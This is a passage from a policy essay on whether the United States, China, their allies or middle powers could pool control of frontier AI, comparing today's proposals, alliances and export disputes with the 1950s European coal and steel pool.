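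China talks more about global governance. In July it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, with 29 founding members. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among them, and reports that Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years. Apart from China, none of the members the article names has a company at the AI frontier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Those aims give WAICO no power to overrule China's decisions about Chinese companies.

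In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers running restricted models abroad but exempts technology that is already public. So while China called for international cooperation, it was tightening its own control of AI, much as Washington was doing with chips.

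Britain wants to bring the United States and China together on AI. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check developers, and AI serves the public and is kept from bad actors. The guardrails would not require any government to obey a joint body. The G20 works by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block the plan. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs the support of both.

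### Does Washington expect to lose its lead?

France offered to share control in 1950 because it expected to lose its hold on German steel whatever it did. American officials do not think they are in that position. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He was defending his government's policy, but Huawei's small output also suggests that China is behind. The American lead is shorter in models than in chips, partly because Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models.

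Even a shrinking lead would not necessarily persuade Washington to share control. The United States sets its own export rules and can tighten them when it gets worried, whereas France relied on its allies to limit German steel. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

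A leader that fears losing its lead has reason to share control only if it thinks it has no reasonable way to keep that lead. Otherwise it has reason to race. China, like West Germany in the bargaining example, has a reason to wait, because a state that expects to catch up can hope for better terms later. So the first condition fails for now, though it could be met if Chinese chipmakers closed most of the gap while Washington still had something to trade.

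### What could China offer the leader?

China could offer the United States steadier supplies of materials, larger purchases of American goods, or a promise to stop copying American models. Washington is already trying to get most of these through trade talks and sanctions, without giving up any control of AI. If Trump is right that one country will win, China is unlikely to have anything to offer that would be worth more than winning.

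Pooling control under rules that protect the American lead would run into the problem that helped sink the atomic plan of 1946. Such rules could give Washington a majority of the votes, as in Intelsat, or set higher compute limits for American companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who warn that a rival will not see a proposal that locks in one country's advantage as fair. America's partners accepted its majority in Intelsat partly because they could not yet launch their own satellites, but China already has capable AI companies and does not depend on American protection.

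Washington's best offer to China would be chips, but that offer may be losing its value. China can buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but Bessent said orders were few because China wants to build its own chips. I cannot see a version of the second condition that both governments would accept today, unless the leading country came to value safety more than its lead.

### Do the two countries need each other?

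The third condition, mutual dependence, comes closest to holding. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors, hard drives and missiles. The United States and its allies control the best chips and much of the machinery for making them. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare earth exports. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed a truce under which China suspended those controls for a year and the United States cut some tariffs.

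Both sides have used this dependence to win short truces. In September 2026 they extended the truce by only two months, while American officials complained that rare earth deliveries were falling short (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported in November that the leaders would maintain the truce beyond January, but AsiaOne reported two days later that its future still depended on their December meeting in Miami.

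Each government is also trying to end its dependence on the other. China is building its own chips, and Bessent wants the United States to "de-risk". Each country's need for the other's rare earths or chips could fade, as France's need for German coal did, perhaps before the two countries draft a treaty.

### Could fear of accidents replace an outside sponsor?

No state is strong enough to press the United States and China into a deal and protect them afterwards. Britain presents itself as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*), but a broker can only suggest terms.

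A shared fear of losing control of AI might partly substitute for a sponsor, because a system that escaped control could harm both countries, whichever one built it. In a November letter to Burnham, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

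Suppose, using invented numbers, that control of advanced AI is worth 100 and the winner of the race takes all of it. Washington thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and Beijing thinks it has a 45% chance. They cannot both be right, but each will act on its own estimate. Washington will want at least 70 from a pool and Beijing at least 45, a total of 115 when there is only 100 to divide. For a deal to be possible, fear would have to lower their combined demands by at least 15.

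Now suppose both believe that racing carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and that joint control would prevent it. Racing is then worth 56 to Washington and 36 to Beijing. Together they need only 92, so a deal can make both better off.

| Who believes in the danger? | Chance of disaster needed for a deal |
|---|---|
| Both governments | Above about 13% |
| Only Washington | Above about 21% |
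| Only Beijing | Above about 33% |

The needed chance would be lower if a disaster were worse than losing the race, and higher if joint control would reduce the danger without eliminating it.

Trump does not seem close to any of these figures. In September he complained that people were warning about "things that won't happen". Xi said at the Washington summit that AI should stay "always under human control", but he did not offer to let anyone else verify this for Chinese AI. In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing with each other, which makes cooperation hard.

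Fear of dangerous AI also cannot protect a pool's members as the United States protected the Coal and Steel Community's members in 1951. If either Washington or Beijing cheated, fear would not help the other. It might even lead a government to race harder, if that government trusted itself with the technology more than it trusted its rival.

### Which narrow scope might suit both?

The seventh condition, limits on what each state gives up, is easiest to meet for incident reports. A government that reports an accident reveals little about how its models work, and the channel already exists, at least formally. The two governments would still need to agree on what counts as an incident, and either could choose not to report an embarrassing one.

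Shared testing would require more cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the Miami meeting, and American and Chinese officials could use the same tests without seeing each other's models. Joint testing would be harder. Jeffrey Ding studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that more complex technology required more trust between the two sides, because explaining it could expose secrets.

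Joint control of the largest training runs would matter most, and there are few enough of them to monitor. But a large run produces a general-purpose model, which can both help a hospital and find weaknesses in an enemy's computer network. France could join Euratom because the treaty did not cover its weapons. Negotiators could not easily exclude military uses from a pool that covered frontier training runs, and an exclusion would let each government hide a run under it.

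### What have people proposed?

The best-known proposal is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out how governments could build one in stages. National safety institutes would first test frontier models, then agree on common safeguards, and finally let the agency monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. Each government would still regulate its own companies.

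Belfield would back this agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries without an approved set of rules could not import advanced chips. Officials would give each chip an identity number, record who held it and carry out random audits. This import ban would work well against countries that have to import their chips, but it would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of them, and would weaken as China learned to make its own.

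Belfield expects these institutions to create their own pressure to close loopholes and prevent free-riding. This resembles Haas's idea of spillover, which depends on interest groups that are free to lobby, but Chinese companies and unions do not have that freedom.

A more ambitious proposal is a single joint laboratory, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested in 2023 in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. It would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other such work. Like the atomic plan of 1946, this would take the most dangerous work out of national hands. The paper leaves aside whether governments would accept the ban.

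The third approach is a treaty that limits the largest training runs. Researchers at MIRI, an American institute that studies AI risk, drafted one in 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would cap the computation anyone could use to train a model, and inspectors would track chips to check that nobody exceeded it.

| Proposal | What governments would hand over | Does it pool control? |
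|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (agreed in 2026) | Nothing, since each decides what to report | No |
| Manchester Compact | A promise to have developers checked | No |
| AI agency like the IAEA | The right to inspect some sites | No, it checks national control |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Some freedom to buy and sell chips | Mostly no, unless a joint body decides who may import |
| Cap on training runs | The right to exceed the cap | Only if a joint body can change the cap over a member's objection |
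| Single joint laboratory | All work on the most advanced AI | Yes |

A cap written into a treaty is a form of arms control, because each state accepts a fixed limit and nobody can order it to do anything new. But the parties would have to keep changing the limit as costs fell. If every change needed both governments' consent, either could make the cap irrelevant by refusing to update it. If a joint body could change it by majority vote, the treaty would pool control, and both governments would be much less likely to sign.

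### Would an AI crisis change the answer?

A serious accident could change both governments' estimates of the danger at once. Zaidi and Dafoe found that the shock of the atomic bomb made leaders consider proposals between 1944 and 1951 that would normally have looked naive. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had another shock when they nearly went to war over missiles in Cuba. Within ten months they had agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

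Washington and Beijing would also start with some advantages. They already have a dialogue and publicly agree that humans should stay in control. The AI companies might not resist as the steelmakers did. ABC News reports that Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also scaled back development. If both men wanted rules that bound their competitors, an American president would have an easier time than Schuman or Adenauer did.

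There is a strong case that the United States and China could not pool control of frontier AI. The atomic bomb was about as large a shock as a technology can deliver, and Stalin responded with a crash programme to build his own. After the Cuban crisis, the two superpowers set up a hotline and accepted limits on testing, but kept full control of their own weapons. These measures are much more like the incident channel and the cap on training runs than like the High Authority.

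An AI accident might also be hard to interpret. If a Chinese model caused it, American officials could cite it as a reason to stay ahead, as Bessent already does with cyberattacks. If an American model caused it, Beijing could argue that Washington was unfit to lead a joint body. Each side might suspect the other of hiding the cause, and establishing it could require records that neither wants to show.

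Inspection seems feasible, but pooled control seems unlikely. A bad enough accident could plausibly lead both governments to accept inspectors at their largest data centres, or a temporary cap on training. To accept orders from a joint body, each would also have to believe that it could not win the race safely, and that the other would not use a pause to overtake it. A single disaster could convince them of the first, but the second would require a way to check compliance, which they would have to start building before the disaster.

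## Could allies and middle powers pool frontier AI?

On 12 June 2026 the American government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were then Anthropic's most capable models. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

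The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told them about a jailbreak his researchers found. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

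In late June, the US government first let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the ban.

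The ban alarmed middle powers, meaning states with substantial economies but no frontier AI company. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, described AI as infrastructure that others could unplug (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

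### Is this like French dependence on Ruhr coke?

French steelmakers were in a similar position in 1950. They needed Ruhr coal, which another country could ration, and the mines charged French mills more than German ones.

Yet French mills could not make steel without coke, whereas most users of Fable 5 could switch to another model within hours. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) predicted little short-term harm because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable, openly published models were only months behind, and European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their services.

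That reassurance weakened within about a week, when OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Two American suppliers are not independent substitutes if one government can restrict both. Open models are a better safeguard because nobody can switch off a copy that a hospital already runs on its own machines, but many of the best ones are Chinese.

France also had more bargaining power in 1950. It had votes in the Ruhr Authority and a share in the occupation, and West Germany wanted both to end. European governments had no vote on the June directive and no controls over American industry to give up. They could try to build something of their own or complain, as the European Commission did (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

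### What are governments already sharing?

On 2 December 2026, seven states and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research laboratory that will be a non-profit. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), and governments will contribute time on public computers.

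The laboratory will study new kinds of model, such as ones that simulate the physical world, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). Le Fil IA, whose articles are written by AI agents, puts the computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year. If correct, that equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. The €800 million would cover about three weeks of the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed in May to pay for capacity at the Colossus data centre.

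*Frontier AI initiative*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, describes a very similar project that France, Germany and the Commission had planned for the first quarter of 2026, which was probably EFAI's forerunner. CFG advised the founders to avoid consensus voting. Even if they do, a majority could decide only what the laboratory does, not what companies such as France's Mistral do, so EFAI pools only capacity.

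The EU's "gigafactories" are larger. In July the Commission invited companies to bid to build seven data centres, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. It offered €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract €20 billion from investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Together the seven would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion has been committed. The gigafactories also pool capacity, but the winning companies will run them, and no government will have to accept its neighbours' decisions about its own AI industry.

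Pax Silica, which the United States launched in 2025, is an alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals and to counter China. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain. The EU joined in late June, less than three weeks after the directive and despite initial French opposition, as Brookings recounts. The declaration is not binding, so Pax Silica does not pool control, and it pools little capacity.

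Washington may still try to limit what members do elsewhere. In August Reuters (via TechCentral) reported a draft State Department letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI in June. According to the version in The Jerusalem Post, the draft described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was China's new AI organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined as well as Pax Silica. The draft was undated and the State Department would not comment, so it is not publicly known whether the letter was sent.

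If Washington adopted that wording, members would lose some freedom without gaining a vote on American policy. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by CEPA, complained of "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington". He cited the American decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25% fee while asking partners to coordinate their export controls.

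### What have people proposed?

The *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, proposes that middle powers set up a joint developer to train advanced models that none could afford alone. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want a public research laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre in Geneva. In a 2025 plan for such a laboratory, CFG estimated the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, mostly for compute. That is several times what CERN spends in a year.

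Two other proposals would include the United States. Haydn Belfield, who proposed the Secure Chips Agreement, also suggested an American-led partnership in which allied governments and private companies would develop frontier AI together. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI will be mostly a commercial product, so the satellite consortium is a closer precedent than CERN or the Manhattan Project. The United States could offer partners a share of the ownership and profits while keeping most of the control, as it did with Intelsat.

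Brookings favours selective pooling, in which middle powers share particular resources and keep the rest under national control. AI Frontiers gives the example of joint buying, as with the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed together.

| Proposal | What members would share | Does it pool control? |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-power developer | Money, compute and staff | Over the joint models, but not over members' own companies |
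| CERN for AI | A laboratory and its computers | No, only capacity |
| American-led partnership | Development of frontier models | Only if allies could outvote Washington |
| Intelsat-style consortium | Ownership, profits and votes | Partly, since the leader could keep a majority |
| Selective pooling | Chosen items, such as purchasing | Usually no |

None of these would let a joint body give orders to existing AI companies as the High Authority could to steelmakers, unless governments added that power. An Intelsat-style consortium would come closest if members also agreed to stop their own companies from competing with it.

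### Could a pool afford the frontier?

CFG reports that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year, and that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train one. The next table compares keeping up with the frontier to matching the previous year's frontier. It assumes that a frontier model costs €1 billion in 2027 and that the cost of training to a given level of capability falls 10-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess.

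| Year | Cost of a frontier model | Cost of matching last year's frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | €1 billion | €0.03 billion |
| 2028 | €3.5 billion | €0.1 billion |
| 2029 | €12 billion | €0.35 billion |
| 2030 | €43 billion | €1.2 billion |

The gigafactories' entire €30 billion would not pay for one frontier model in 2030. A pool that accepted being a year behind could afford to keep building models for much longer. These figures are rough because they leave out the cost of experiments, and it is uncertain how fast the cost of matching an existing model falls.

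If a pool's models trail the frontier by a year, its members could instead download open models of similar quality. The best reason to pool anyway is that foreign developers could stop publishing their models or hide flaws in them. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation whom Nolan interviewed, doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points justifies the cost of a race. She would rather see Europe build smaller, more efficient models.

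Money alone would not guarantee success either. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, but according to AI Frontiers its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Electricity in the EU can also cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China.

Governments that share a project also argue about where to put it. In July 1952 the six foreign ministers talked all night before provisionally choosing Luxembourg as the seat of the High Authority, partly because Belgium insisted on Liège when the others would have accepted Brussels. A dispute between France and Japan over where to build ITER, an international fusion reactor, delayed the project for about a year and a half, until the partners chose a French site in 2005. The four Eurofighter countries avoided such a dispute by giving each country its own final assembly line, which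 is an expensive way to build one type of aircraft. Spreading chips over seven sites has a similar drawback, because it is harder to train one model across distant data centres.

The sceptics' strongest objection is that a pooled effort would still depend on American chips. Stan notes that the gigafactories' chips would be American. LUMI-AI, a €388 million supercomputer for Finland, will run on chips from the American company AMD (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited imports of advanced chips by Poland and Luxembourg, both now members of EFAI, but not by France and Germany. Trump's administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

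European data centres would still reduce the risk of a sudden cut-off. The US government can stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models in one evening, but it cannot easily take back chips that are already running in Finland. A ban on new chips would do harm gradually, as the existing ones became outdated.

### What do the middle powers hold?

- Lithography machines. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips.
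- Memory. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.
- Manufacturing. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals and tools.
- Testing. AI Frontiers counts Britain as the main centre for evaluating models.
- Markets and data. European, Canadian and Indian companies build products on American models, which earns the developers money and shows them how people use their systems.

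So the United States needs its allies more than the June directive suggests. But these supplies are hard to use as a threat. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, chip factories would keep using the machines they have, and ASML and its customers in Taiwan and South Korea would lose money first. ASML's most advanced machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington legal power over their sale. American pressure helped persuade the Dutch not to sell them to China.

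Compute is another possible source of influence. AI Frontiers argues that American developers are short of it and would hesitate to support restrictions on a continent that hosted their data centres. This argument depends on the companies making the decision, but in June Anthropic could not prevent the ban.

The closest modern equivalent of the coal and steel pool would be joint control of these supplies. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could agree to let a joint body license exports of their chipmaking machines and memory chips, and to obey its decisions even when outvoted. Together they could then bargain with Washington for guaranteed access to American models. Each would also give the others partial control of one of its most valuable industries, which none of the best-known proposals requires.

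### Which grouping comes closest?

Conditions 1 to 4 and 7 give different results for the three groupings that people have in mind.

| Condition | European states alone | Middle powers together | United States and its allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expiring advantage | No: none leads in AI | Partly: China is trying to replace Dutch and Korean supplies | No: Washington expects to keep its lead |
| 2. Compensation for the stronger side | Partly: France could win contracts for its companies | Unclear: the Dutch and Koreans would want a high price for sharing control | Partly: Washington could keep a majority of votes |
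| 3. Mutual dependence | Weak: all of them need American chips | Partly: their supplies fit together, but American companies design the chips | Yes: each side holds inputs the other needs |
| 4. Outside sponsor | Partly: the United States protects them but does not press for a pool | Partly: it protects most of them and might oppose a pool | No: the strongest power would be a member |
| 7. Limits on what is given up | Yes: EFAI covers only research | Yes, if members share a few supplies | Difficult: frontier models have military uses |

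The Europeans can form a pool most easily because they are giving up little. The United States and its allies have the strongest economic reasons to combine, as they did in Intelsat, but Washington has no need to hurry. In 1964 it needed foreign ground stations to run a worldwide telephone service. In 2026 it can sell AI abroad through ordinary contracts, and it gets help with supply chains through Pax Silica without sharing any decisions.

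The fourth condition has changed most since 1950, when American officials pressed France to act and welcomed a European authority. The draft letter on "duplicative initiatives" raises the possibility that Washington would discourage a pool it does not lead. Fear of their own protector now gives middle powers a reason to combine that France lacked. None of the six historical cases began with such a fear, so they give little guidance on whether it can hold a pool together. The EU's decision to join Pax Silica weeks after the cut-off suggests that, for now, this fear has pushed governments towards Washington at least as much as towards each other.

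### A bargain over contracts, or a small start?

Liberal intergovernmentalism would explain the European projects by what each government wants for its own companies and regions. LUMI-AI fits this explanation well. Finland gets the computer, the French state-owned company Bull gets the order to build it, and EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, shares the cost with six countries. On the day EFAI launched, eight European groups including Mistral, Airbus and BMW pledged to speed up AI development, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026).

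The theory also explains why nobody has created a High Authority for AI. France needed a binding institution in 1951 because Germany might later have kept its coal for itself. No member of EFAI yet has anything comparable to withhold. That could change if the laboratory succeeds, because its forerunner's plan was to hand promising work to private companies once they could raise their own money. Governments would then argue over whose companies got it.

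Neofunctionalists would look for pressures to widen the project. A laboratory that uses public computing time needs rules for dividing that time among members. If it trains valuable models, it will need common security checks for staff, and its researchers may ask for shared rules on data. Each problem would give officials a reason to propose more joint authority, as the theory of spillover predicts.

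Governments blocked most such proposals in the 1950s, and EFAI starts with less authority than the High Authority had and no court that private firms can turn to. Early evidence will come from small decisions, such as whether a majority can assign time on a Finnish or Italian computer over the host government's objection. If it can, the members will have pooled a little control as well as sharing their machines.
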